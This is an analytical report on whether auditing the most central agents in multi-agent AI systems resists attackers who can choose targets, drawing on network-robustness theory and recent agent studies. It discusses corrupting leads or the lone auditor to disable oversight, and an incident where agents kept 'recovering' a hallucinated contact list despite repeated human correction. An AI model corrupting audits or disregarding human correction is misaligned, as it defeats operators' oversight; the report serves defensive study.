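# Auditing the most central AI agents first: is it sound when an attacker can choose the target?

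## Agents, hubs, audits and the question

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge, usually because they share a task. An agent here is a large language model, the kind of model that powers chatbots, together with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the result and plans the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They use the term "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call to a program's interface, or a file that both agents can edit.

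Links between agents let them divide a job too large for any one of them, but they also spread mistakes. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that chains of delegation pass on goals as well as information, so a goal that one agent distorts reaches every agent further down the chain.

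Operators respond with audits, which are checks on what agents produce. Audits take time and money, so some designs start with the agents that have the most connections or the most influence. An attacker can study those connections too. Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed in 2000 that networks held together by a few highly connected points survive random failures but break under attacks on those points. Does auditing the central agents first protect a system from such an attacker, or does it lead the attacker to target other agents?

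### Orchestrators, leads and workers

*InconLens* (2026) counts centralised systems, in which one agent coordinates the rest, among the most widely used designs. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the coordinating agent, or orchestrator, receives a task, splits it up, sends the pieces to other agents and combines their results into one output.

Systems for larger jobs add a middle layer of agents. Wilson Lin, who works on agent systems at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, first tried agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents held the file's locks for too long, and twenty of them slowed to the throughput of two or three. They also avoided hard tasks. The later design, described in *Towards self-driving codebases*, has three kinds of agent. A root planner owns the whole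 job, subplanners own slices of it, and workers write the code. A worker has no view of the larger system. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff covering what it did and any concerns or deviations, and the system delivers the handoff to the planner that requested the task. With this design, agents worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention. Below, "lead" means an agent in the middle layer, such as one of Lin's subplanners.

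Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and startups and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations outside software development were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Where companies did combine agents, one agent typically passed a query to another and took no further part.

Leads condense what their workers send them, which gives them considerable control over what the orchestrator sees. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) works through a small case exactly. Nine workers vote yes or no, and each of three leads collects three votes. If every lead forwards its count of yes votes, the orchestrator can reconstruct the true majority from three messages instead of nine. If every lead forwards only the majority view of its own branch, the final verdict differs from the true majority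 in 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns. For example, if two branches each have two yes votes and the third has none, the orchestrator sees two branches to one in favour, although the workers voted five to four against. These errors occur even when all the leads are honest, and a corrupted lead could cause a wrong verdict under other voting patterns too.

### The work graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points and the links between them. The *work graph* of a multi-agent system has a point for each agent and a link wherever one agent passes messages or results to another. Krishnamaneni and Kurni record authority separately, in a "control graph" that shows which agents may delegate to which. The two graphs can differ, for instance when an agent reads the output of another agent it cannot instruct.

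The *degree* of an agent is the number of links it has. When the direction of a link matters, the graph is directed and arrows replace the lines. *MOC* (2026) gives the usual formal version, a grid in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if information flows from agent *i* to agent *j* and 0 otherwise. The sum of column *j* is the *in-degree* of agent *j*, the number of agents that feed it. The sum of row *j* is its *out-degree*, the number of agents it feeds. A *path* is a sequence of links from one agent to another, which must follow the arrows in a directed graph. Bad content spreads along paths, so an agent can harm agents it has no direct link to.

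A *hub* is an agent with far more links than most others in the same network. *Centrality* is any numerical score of how important an agent's position in the work graph is. Degree is the simplest such score. Others account for whole paths, and two scores can rank different agents highest.

### Ten agents

The running example in this report is a small system in which an orchestrator is linked to two leads, A and B. Lead A has four workers and lead B has three.

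| Agent | Linked to | Degree | Harm from an undetected compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Leads A and B | 2 | 10 |
| Lead A | Orchestrator, workers A1 to A4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lead B | Orchestrator, workers B1 to B3 | 4 | 6 |
| Workers A1 to A4 | Lead A | 1 | 2 each |
| Workers B1 to B3 | Lead B | 1 | 2 each |

The system has nine links and no loops, so exactly one path joins any two agents. Content from worker A1 reaches worker B3 through lead A, the orchestrator and lead B. Tasks go down each link and results come back up. If we count only results, lead A has an in-degree of 4 and an out-degree of 1, and each worker has an in-degree of 0.

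The two leads are the hubs of this system by degree. The orchestrator has only two links, fewer than either lead, but its harm, shown in the last column, is the largest. An auditor who ranked agents by degree alone would check both leads before the orchestrator. A hierarchy can easily produce this mismatch because the top agent talks only to the layer directly below.

The harm values 10, 6 and 2 are stipulated, in arbitrary units. Each stands for the damage to the whole system when an attacker controls that one agent and no audit notices. This is larger than the damage visible in the agent's own output. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by running the same queries through a simulated finance assistant with seven specialist agents, with and without an attack. Local harm is the deviation in the parts the attacker touched, and global harm is the deviation across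 all the agents that took part. For example, a changed account number looks like a small error where the attacker inserts it, but it leads to a wrongly approved transfer once the other agents treat it as evidence. Of the four kinds of attack tested, corrupting a single specialist gave the highest ratio of global to local harm. The values used here represent global harm, but no experiment determines their size, so conclusions that depend on the exact numbers deserve little weight.

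### Audits and why operators ration them

In an *audit*, another model, a program or a person checks an agent's output or behaviour and can pass, block or isolate the agent. The simplest kind is what Anthropic calls generator-verifier, in which one agent produces a draft and a second accepts it or returns it with objections. The second agent is only as good as its criteria. If told only to check whether the work is good, it tends to approve everything.

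The *audit budget* is the number of audits that the operator can carry out in one round of work. Human reviewers reach this limit almost at once because agents produce output faster than people can read it; Lin's system peaked at about 1,000 saved code changes an hour. Automated audits are quicker but can still add substantial running time. In the *MAS-Shield* tests (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), majority voting on outputs added 48 percent to running time with six agents and no attack under way.

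Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, tested how accuracy changes with the audit budget, meaning the share of candidate outputs that an auditor inspects. They turned logic questions into tasks for teams of agents and made a fifth of the agents malicious. Without audits, the teams answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 92 percent when no agent was malicious. Accuracy rose to 76 percent with 20 percent of outputs audited, 86 percent with 40 percent audited and 89 percent with all of them audited. Going from 40 percent to full auditing added three points of accuracy but raised total token use (tokens are the chunks of text by which model use is billed) by 38 percent. It also produced more false alarms, which give even an operator with unlimited money some reason not to audit everything. In runs without malicious agents, the auditor wrongly flagged none of the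 tasks at the smallest budget, about 5 percent at the middle one and 12 percent under full auditing.

Sending all work through one agent can also slow a system down. Lin at first had a single agent handle quality control and merging. Hundreds of workers had to queue for it, which limited the speed of the whole system, so Lin's team removed it.

*Hub-first auditing* concentrates limited auditing effort on the agents with the highest centrality. MAS-Shield, for example, scores agents by their position in the graph and audits the top 30 percent. One reason to start with hubs is that attacks from them can succeed more often. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reported that in a six-agent star, where one hub links to five outer agents, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.65 when launched from the hub and 0.24 when launched from an outer agent. Central agents are also convenient to audit because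 an orchestrator's messages summarise the state of the whole job. Finally, they tend to produce less text. When Cursor had a newer version of its system rebuild a database engine, the workers accounted for at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run and more than 90 percent in most, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, so auditing every planner would mean reading a small fraction of the text.

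The ten-agent example gives the same impression. Suppose exactly one agent goes wrong, each of the ten is equally likely to be the one, and an audit never misses. With no audits, the expected harm is 36/10, or 3.6. Auditing the orchestrator and the two leads cuts it to 1.4, while auditing three workers cuts it only to 3.0.

That calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to fail. In network theory, an *error* strikes agents at random, while an *attack* strikes agents that an adversary has chosen. An adversary who knows where the audits fall has no reason to choose evenly. Even without an adversary, a change in the pattern of failure can turn a good rule for allocating checks into a bad one. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's voting model, a verifier can overrule the nine workers in about a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of all cases the workers share misleading evidence. If that evidence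 fools each worker 80 percent of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.9 percent of verdicts wrong, and checking at random leaves 9.1 percent. If it fools each worker 90 percent of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 10.0 percent wrong, and checking at random leaves 9.4 percent. The workers then tend to be wrong together, so many of the errors are in unanimous verdicts, which the close-vote rule never checks.

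### Three questions in one

Whether hub-first auditing is sound against an attacker who can choose the target is three separate questions, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the hub is still worth attacking once an audit covers it. Real audits miss things, and the orchestrator in the example does five times the harm of a worker, so an attacker might accept a high risk of detection there. How high a risk depends on how often the audit fails and how much the attacker loses if the attempt fails.

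Another question is where the attacker goes if the hubs are no longer worth attacking. In the example, an operator who audits the orchestrator and both leads leaves seven workers unchecked. Each is worth only 2, but an attacker could corrupt several. A corrupted worker might still be caught, because its results pass through an audited lead, but that depends largely on what the auditor reads. In BRA-Audit, an audit of one output also covers the unchecked steps that led to it, so the auditor can catch a bad worker further up the path. An auditor that read only the lead's final message might well miss that worker.

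The remaining question is about the auditors, and answering it takes a second network, separate from the work graph. This *audit graph* shows which auditor checks which agent. If a single model audits the orchestrator and both leads, it has three outgoing links in the audit graph, which makes it a hub. MAS-Shield describes a lone auditor as a single point of failure, because an attacker can target it and it can hallucinate like any other model. The table of harm values has no row for the auditor. An attacker who corrupts the auditor gains no direct control over any of the ten agents, but disables all three audits at once.

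## Random failure, deliberate attack and the point where a network breaks

The distinction between errors and attacks comes from computer simulations in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) deleted nodes from several networks, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured how well the surviving nodes stayed linked. A node is any point in a graph, and in a work graph the nodes are agents. The researchers had the Internet and living cells in mind rather than AI agents, and deleting a node is a cruder intervention than corrupting or auditing one. But their simulations, and the theory that followed within a year, explain why a few nodes can matter far more than the rest, and under what conditions.

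### Two networks with 20,000 links each

The two main test networks each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so both had a mean degree of 4. They differed only in how the links were distributed among the nodes.

One was a random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link, so most nodes have a degree close to the mean. If the mean is 4, fewer than one node in a hundred has ten or more links, and a network of 10,000 nodes will almost never contain one with twenty.

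The other network grew one node at a time. Each new node linked to two existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already had, so well-connected nodes gained links faster. The share of nodes with degree $k$ falls off roughly as $k^{-3}$, and about 140 of the 10,000 nodes have at least twenty links. Physicists call a network *scale-free* if its degrees follow such a power law, $P(k) \propto k^{-\alpha}$. When the exponent $\alpha$ is smaller, large degrees are less rare and the hubs are bigger.

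Albert and colleagues tracked two quantities as they deleted nodes. One was the average shortest path, the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The other was the size of the largest cluster, the biggest group of nodes that can still reach one another, as a share of the original network.

In the random graph, the average path lengthened steadily as nodes were deleted, at about the same rate whether the deletions were random or aimed at the best-connected nodes. In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5 percent of the nodes left the average path unchanged, but deleting the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so a random deletion usually hits a node that few routes pass through. Deleting the hubs does more damage because they carry the long-range routes. In a smaller pair of networks with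 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes had direct links to over 60 percent of the scale-free network but only 27 percent of the random graph.

The largest cluster in the random graph held together up to a critical fraction of deletions and then broke into small pieces. In the scale-free network under random deletion, the largest cluster shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off, with no such breaking point except perhaps at extreme losses. Under attack, it broke apart at a smaller fraction of deletions than in the random graph.

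The paper's original text puts the collapse of the random graph at 28 percent of nodes deleted, and the collapse of the scale-free network under attack at 18 percent. Both figures predate an *Erratum* that *Nature*, which published the paper, printed in January 2001. The 28 percent cannot be right for random deletion, because percolation theory gives 75 percent for a random graph with a mean degree of 4. *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, gives the formula that yields 75 percent. It also describes attacks as breaking both kinds of network at a much lower fraction of nodes deleted than random deletion does, with the scale-free network breaking first. The main contrast therefore holds, but the original suggestion that a random graph falls apart in the same way under errors and attacks does not.

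Albert and colleagues repeated the deletions on two real networks. The first was a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links, in which each node stood for a whole domain of routers and computers. Randomly deleting 2.5 percent of the domains left the average path length unchanged, and the later review raises that figure to 60 percent. Deleting the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average path length. The map broke up once an attack had removed about 3 percent of the domains, or fewer than 200. Only about 0.3 percent of routers regularly malfunctioned at the time, far too few to cause trouble.

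The second real network was a sample of the web with 325,729 pages and about 1.5 million hyperlinks. Under attack, it broke up once 6.7 percent of its pages had been removed. Hyperlinks have a direction, as messages between agents do, and this complicated the measurements. Some pages could not reach others even before any deletion, so the average path length was calculated only for pairs with a route between them. Whether two pages belonged to the same cluster could depend on which page the search started from. The simulated attacker ranked pages by out-degree because anyone can see a page's outgoing links on the page itself, whereas counting its incoming links requires a map of the whole web. An outsider attacking a system of agents may similarly have to rank targets by whatever links are visible.

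### Deriving the threshold

A large network that holds together has a *giant component*, a connected group containing a sizeable share of all the nodes. The *percolation threshold* is the fraction of nodes whose removal makes the giant component disappear. In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000) worked out this threshold for random removal. They needed only the degrees of the nodes and assumed that the wiring is otherwise random.

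Suppose we pick a link at random and follow it to one end. The node we reach will tend to have more links than a typical node, because a node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one. The expected degree of the node we reach is

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

where $\langle k \rangle$ is the mean degree and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the mean of the squared degrees. We used up one of that node's links to get there. If $\kappa$ is greater than 2, the node offers more than one onward link on average, the nodes beyond it do too, and the connected group keeps growing. If $\kappa$ is less than 2, the chain dies out. The threshold is therefore at $\kappa = 2$. The argument ignores loops, which would lead back to nodes already counted, but in a large random network near its breaking point loops are rare enough to neglect.

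Now remove a fraction $p$ of the nodes at random. Each surviving node keeps each of its links with probability $1-p$. The mean degree falls to $\langle k \rangle (1-p)$, and the mean squared degree becomes $\langle k^2 \rangle (1-p)^2 + \langle k \rangle p(1-p)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the new value of $\kappa$, which is $\kappa(1-p) + p$. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for $p$ gives the critical fraction:

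$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}$$

In a random graph, the variance of the degrees equals their mean, so $\kappa = \langle k \rangle + 1$ and the threshold is $1 - 1/\langle k \rangle$. At a mean degree of 4, the threshold is 0.75.

For a power law, the threshold depends on the exponent $\alpha$. The mean squared degree is a sum of terms proportional to $k^{2-\alpha}$, up to the largest degree in the network, and it grows without limit as the largest degree grows if $\alpha$ is 3 or less. The mean degree stays finite if $\alpha$ is above 2. So when $\alpha$ is above 2 and no more than 3, $\kappa$ grows with the size of the network, $1/(\kappa-1)$ shrinks towards zero, and the threshold approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues took 2.5 as the exponent for the Internet and estimated that the largest degree in a network of $N$ nodes is then about $N^{2/3}$, and that $\kappa$ is about the square root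 of the largest degree. A million nodes would give a largest degree of 10,000 and a $\kappa$ of 100, and random failures would have to remove 99 percent of the nodes to destroy the giant component.

The growth model has an exponent of 3, and at that exponent $\kappa$ rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. If we treat the wiring as random, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.9 for 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4. That is higher than the random graph's 0.75, but enough random failures would still break the network.

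### Removing the hubs on purpose

A second paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001), adapts the calculation to an attacker who removes the best-connected fraction $p$ of the nodes. Removing every node with degree above some value $\tilde{K}$ caps the degrees of the survivors and cuts their links to the removed hubs. Because the wiring is random, each link end belonging to a survivor is cut with probability $\tilde{p}$, the share of all link ends that belonged to the hubs. The earlier formula then applies, with $\tilde{p}$ in place of $p$ and $\kappa$ recalculated for the capped degrees.

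For an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, $\tilde{p}$ is the cube root of $p$, and the equations reduce to $\sqrt{\tilde{K}} + 1/\sqrt{\tilde{K}} = 3$. The solution is a cap of about 6.9 links, which means removing 5.6 percent of the nodes. Those nodes hold about 38 percent of the link ends. Cohen and colleagues also found that routes become much longer before the network breaks. In an intact network, the distance between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Near the threshold, it grows with the square root of the size of the largest cluster, so communication is very slow while the network still counts as connected.

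Even 5.6 percent was too generous to the network. Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in their *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, objected that Cohen and colleagues had treated degree as a continuous quantity, although a node cannot have 1.3 links. With whole-number degrees, the exact condition for the breaking point is

$$\sum_{k \le \tilde{K}} k(k-1)P(k) = \langle k \rangle$$

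where the sum runs over the nodes that the attack leaves in place. At an exponent of 2.5, it gives a threshold of about 1.8 percent, a third of the earlier figure. Dorogovtsev and Mendes traced the gap to dead ends, the nodes with a single link, which connect to the network without connecting anything else to it. In a whole-number power law with this exponent, about 75 percent of nodes are dead ends. Cohen and colleagues had tested their theory on simulated networks, but they generated the degrees by rounding a continuous variable, which makes only about 46 percent of nodes dead ends. The simulations agreed with the theory because both left out many of the dead ends.

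The same condition gives attack thresholds for the two networks of 2000. For the random graph with a mean degree of 4, the threshold is about 0.36, roughly half the 0.75 for random removal. For the growth model, again treating the wiring as random, it is about 0.17, close to the 18 percent originally reported. Some nodes always have more links than others, so an informed attacker has an advantage even in a network without real hubs. Hubs increase that advantage. The random threshold is about twice the attack threshold in the random graph, five times in the growth model, and over fifty times at an exponent of 2.5.

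Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000), in *Network robustness and fragility*, solved a more general problem, in which a node's chance of surviving can depend on its degree in any way. Random removal and attack are special cases. Their solution also cleared up a disagreement about whether scale-free networks are fragile. Andrei Broder and colleagues had found that the web kept a giant component even after every page with more than five links was removed, which suggested that it was robust. Callaway and colleagues showed that the same data fit both descriptions, robust and fragile. At an exponent of 2.7, an attacker has to remove every node with more than about ten links to destroy the giant component, but only about 1 percent of the nodes have that many. That percentage is the better guide when the effort of an attack or an audit grows with the number of nodes.

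### Dead ends and the size of the largest hub

Dead ends, nodes with only one link, also make a network less resilient to random failure. Link, LaViolette and colleagues (2005), in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, simulated networks of about a million nodes whose degrees follow a power law down to one link. At an exponent of 2.5, the giant component held only 60 percent of the nodes before any failed. After half the nodes had failed at random, it held about 25 percent of the survivors. Many of the other survivors were "orphans", working nodes whose neighbours had all failed. The giant component disappeared when about 90 percent of nodes had failed. At an exponent of 3 it disappeared at 58 percent, and at 3.3 it disappeared at 25 percent.

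Most of the surviving nodes had lost contact with the main group long before the 90 percent threshold. The existence of a giant component is therefore a poor measure of how many nodes remain useful. If a system of agents behaved like this network, losing half the agents at random would cut off three quarters of the remaining ones.

Link and colleagues attribute part of the gap between this 90 percent and the 99 percent of Cohen and colleagues to the orphans, but most of it comes from different assumptions about the largest hub. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the largest hub in a network of a million nodes would have 10,000 links. Link and colleagues cut off the distribution at the degree that only one node is expected to have, which is about 220. Putting 220 into the formula of Cohen and colleagues, with whole-number degrees, gives a threshold of 90 percent. The well-known resilience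 to random failure thus depends on a few enormous hubs, and an operator whose largest hub is modest should not count on it. Callaway and colleagues found the same sensitivity. When they let the power law tail off at around 100 links, the threshold for random removal at an exponent of 2.5 was 83 percent.

### Hubs at the edge of the network

All of these calculations assume that the wiring is random once the degrees are fixed. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that engineers do not wire networks at random, and that assuming they do leads to wrong conclusions about the Internet.

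They drew four small networks with the same list of degrees but different wiring. In two of them, the hubs were in the middle and connected the rest of the network. In another, modelled on Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, the high-degree nodes were near the edge, where each collected traffic from its own local users, and a sparse mesh of low-degree nodes formed the core. Removing a hub from this network cuts off the users behind it but has little effect on everyone else.

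To compare the four networks, Doyle and colleagues multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up the products, and divided by the highest total possible for that list of degrees. The score is high when hubs link to other hubs. The two networks with central hubs scored 1.0 and 0.61, and the Abilene-like one scored 0.34. Random wiring almost always produces high scores, so theories built on it describe networks with central hubs but not ones like Abilene.

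Engineers have good reasons to build the third kind. A router can handle only so much total traffic, so one with many connections can give each only a little capacity. Long-distance cables are expensive, so engineers merge traffic near the users and send it over a few fast lines. For both reasons, they tend to put high-degree routers near the edge. In a simulation with realistic router limits, the Abilene-like network carried 576 billion bits per second, while the network with the most central hubs carried about 5 billion.

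This is a serious objection to the view that the Internet is vulnerable at its hubs, although it does not directly address the 2000 experiment. Doyle and colleagues were describing physical routers, while Albert and colleagues had deleted whole domains from a map one level up. At either level, a list of degrees does not determine which nodes are critical. A similar constraint may apply to AI agents, because an orchestrator can read only so much text. This favours designs like the ten-agent example, where the orchestrator has only two links.

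### Six agents and ten agents

Most current systems of agents are far smaller than the networks in these studies, and the formulas can be badly wrong at that scale. In the six-agent star from the earlier attack tests, the hub has degree 5 and the outer agents have degree 1. The mean degree is 10/6 and the mean squared degree is 30/6, so $\kappa = 3$ and the formula gives a threshold of 0.5.

That number doesn't correspond to anything in the actual star. Removing the hub, a sixth of the agents, leaves five agents with no links at all. Removing three outer agents, half of the system, leaves the other three connected. If three agents fail at random, the hub is among them in 10 of the 20 possible cases, and the survivors are then all isolated. In the other 10 cases, the survivors are all connected.

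The error is worse for larger stars. With 100 outer agents, the formula gives a threshold of 0.98, which implies extreme robustness, but if half the agents fail at random, the hub fails half of the time and everything fails with it. A large scale-free network survives random losses because it has many hubs of various sizes and some will almost certainly be left, whereas a star has only one.

In the ten-agent example, the degrees are 2, 5, 4 and seven 1s, which gives $\kappa = 52/18$, or 2.9, and a threshold of 0.47. But removing the two leads isolates all eight remaining agents. Although the threshold means nothing here, the contrast between errors and attacks still holds. If two agents fail at random, the chance that they are the two leads is 1 in 45, while an attacker who can see the work graph picks them every time.

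The formulas fail here because a giant component has a precise meaning only in a large network, and because they describe the average behaviour of all networks with a given distribution of degrees. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in their review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, point out that the second problem applies to networks of any size, since the operator of a real network wants to know how that particular network will react. They recommend methods that take the actual links as input. These methods compute each node's chance of belonging to the giant component from the chances that its neighbours lead there, repeating the calculation over the whole network until the values are consistent with one another.

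In a small system, an operator can find the most damaging set of agents by trying every combination, without any theory of random graphs. Ten agents have only 1,024 combinations. The problem is computationally hard in general, and Artime and colleagues note that even 50 nodes have about $10^{15}$ possible combinations.

### What the deletions measured

All of these studies treat a node as either present or gone, and measure whether the remaining nodes can still reach one another. Artime and colleagues describe connectivity as a bare minimum that a system needs to function. Researchers do not even agree on how small the largest cluster has to become before the network counts as broken. Published studies have used thresholds of 1, 10, 18 and 80 percent of the original size, depending on the application.

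The ten-agent example shows that connectivity can be a poor measure of function. Removing lead A strands its four workers and leaves a connected group of five. Removing the orchestrator leaves two groups, the larger of which also has five agents. The two losses are equally bad when measured by the size of the largest cluster, but the system can still finish part of its job without lead A, whereas without the orchestrator it has no agent to combine the results.

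The original experiment also did not let one failure cause another. Albert and Barabási give the example of a busy router that fails, sending its traffic to other routers that cannot handle the load. They also describe a later study that did include such dependence, in which Ricard Solé and José Montoya removed species from food webs and counted the further species that died out because they had lost what they depended on. Random removal caused few of these secondary extinctions. When the best-connected species were removed first, secondary extinctions in one web, at Silwood Park in England, reached their maximum after about 16 percent of the species had been removed. Errors and attacks therefore also differ on at least one measure that is closer to function than connectivity is.

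None of the deletion experiments tracked what passes along the links. A corrupted agent stays in the network and keeps sending messages, so the network can be fully connected and full of bad content. Callaway and colleagues pointed out that their equations also describe disease, with nodes as people who can catch an infection and removed nodes as people who are immune. The giant component then marks how far an epidemic can spread, so the hub removals that would ruin a communication network would stop an outbreak. This is the basis of the case for immunising hubs. Applying either result to auditing requires first deciding whether an audited agent is more like a failed node or an immune person.

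## Whether networks of AI agents are scale-free

The thresholds for scale-free networks apply to a network of AI agents only if the number of links per agent at least approximately follows a power law. People sometimes call any network with a few busy nodes scale-free, which mixes up three properties with different consequences.

In a *strict power law*, above some minimum degree, the number of nodes with a given degree falls by the same factor every time the degree doubles. That factor is about 5.7 if the exponent is 2.5. The near-immunity of very large networks to random failure depends on this pattern and on an exponent of no more than 3.

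A *heavy tail* means only that very large degrees are much more common than in a bell curve. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail and can look like a power law over a limited range. Heavy-tailed networks have hubs, so an attacker gains by choosing targets, but how much depends on the actual degrees.

A network can be *centralised*, meaning that a few agents connect most of the others, without being scale-free. The six-agent star is as centralised as a network of six can be, but its degrees take only two values, 5 and 1, so it has no tail to which a power law could be fitted. Larger hierarchies are similar. Suppose a root planner has ten subplanners and each subplanner has 20 workers. The 211 agents have degrees of 10, 21 or 1, which no power law would fit. Deleting the ten subplanners, 5 percent of the agents, still leaves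 every other agent without a single link. Because a system can be very fragile under attack without being scale-free, a failed power-law test gives an operator little reassurance.

### How to test for a power law

Early researchers plotted degree distributions on logarithmic axes and looked for the straight line of a power law, but many other distributions look roughly straight too. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) applied a stricter procedure to 927 data sets of biological, technological, transport, information and social networks.

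They first estimated the exponent together with the minimum degree above which the power law is supposed to hold, because small degrees often do not fit. This procedure produces estimates even for data that look nothing like a power law. They therefore calculated how often data drawn from the fitted law would match it as badly as the observed degrees did, and rejected the power law if this happened less than 10 percent of the time. Finally, they compared the power law with four alternatives, including the log-normal and the exponential, because a power law can pass this test and still fit worse than a log-normal.

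Only 4 percent of the data sets met the strictest standard, which required an exponent between 2 and 3, at least 50 nodes in the tail and, in nearly all versions of the network, no alternative distribution that fitted better. The weakest kind of evidence appeared in 52 percent. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, while a handful of technological and biological networks passed the strict tests.

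The main reply came from Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*. They argued that nobody should expect noisy real networks to follow a pure power law, and adopted a looser definition from statistics. A network counts as power-law if the share of nodes with degree above $k$ is

$$\bar{F}(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

where $\ell(k)$ varies slowly, meaning that $\ell(tk)/\ell(k)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows, for any fixed $t$. A constant qualifies, and so does $\log k$. The growth model in the experiment of 2000 shows why they wanted this freedom. In that model, the share of nodes with $k$ links is proportional to $1/[k(k+1)(k+2)]$, which approaches $k^{-3}$ only at large degrees, so even the textbook scale-free network is not a pure power law.

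Voitalov and colleagues applied three estimators of the power-law exponent to 115 real networks, each with more than 1,000 nodes. By their definition, 49 percent of the undirected networks had power-law degree distributions. Among the directed networks, 24 percent had power laws in both in-degree and out-degree, and 82 percent had one in at least one of the two.

No test can show that a network fails the looser definition, because the definition describes only the limit of infinitely large degrees. Below a cut-off that can be set as high as one likes, the distribution may take any shape. Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on agreement between their estimators. They also accept exponents up to 5, a limit they call arbitrary. That limit is generous if the aim is to predict near-immunity to random failure, which needs an exponent of 3 or less. An operator who has the full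 list of links can avoid the dispute by calculating $\kappa$ from the actual degrees.

### Heavy tails on Moltbook

Most of the evidence on large networks of AI agents comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that launched on 28 January 2026. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta later acquired it. Agents post, comment and vote on the forum, and humans are only supposed to watch. The comments are public, so within days of the launch researchers could map who replied to whom.

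Humans may have run some of the Moltbook accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the platform did little or nothing to verify whether an agent or a human ran an account. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) notes that people write the agents' prompts and objectives, and treats the platform as a hybrid of humans and AI.

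The studies all found heavy-tailed degree distributions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when agents had replied to 11.7 others on average but the median agent had replied to one. Hou and Ji mapped 17,417 accounts and found that the top tenth received nearly half of all interactions.

The evidence for a strict power law is much weaker. Holtz reports an exponent of 1.70, but for activity (posts plus comments per agent) rather than degree. Ting and colleagues use a sample of 3,050 posts and call the distribution of follower counts a power law without testing whether it is one.

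Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, fitted a power law to the degrees in a network of 39,924 accounts and about 1.5 million comments, with a link from each commenter to the post's author. They estimated an exponent of 1.53 for in-degree, the number of different agents who had commented on an agent's posts.

An exponent that low falls outside the theory of random failure set out above, which needs an exponent above 2. The fit is also poor. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was about 0.19, meaning that the observed and fitted shares of agents at or below a given degree differ by up to about 19 percentage points. A pure power law with this exponent would give more than half the agents an in-degree of 1 or 2, but the median was 6. Sodano and colleagues conclude that the network is not strictly scale-free. They did not compare the power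 law with a log-normal, so it is unclear which heavy-tailed distribution fits best.

The tail is also much longer for outgoing connections than for incoming ones. Price and colleagues found that the most prolific commenter had sent comments to 3,473 different agents, whereas no agent had received comments from more than 423. Their lists of the top 20 commenters and the top 20 recipients had no agent in common.

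The totals in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) show the same imbalance. The ten busiest commenters wrote about 42 percent of all comments, while the ten most commented-on agents received less than 2 percent. "The hubs of Moltbook" can therefore mean either the busiest commenters or the most commented-on agents, which are almost separate groups.

### Removing agents from Moltbook

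Sodano and colleagues also repeated the removal experiment of 2000 on Moltbook. They first looked for a core by removing the less connected agents in stages, which left 343 agents, 0.9 percent of the network, each linked to at least 102 others in the group. They then deleted agents from the whole network, either at random, by in-degree, or by out-degree, and measured the giant component as a share of its original size.

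| Agents removed | Agents left | Giant component, random removal | Highest in-degree first | Highest out-degree first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 95% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

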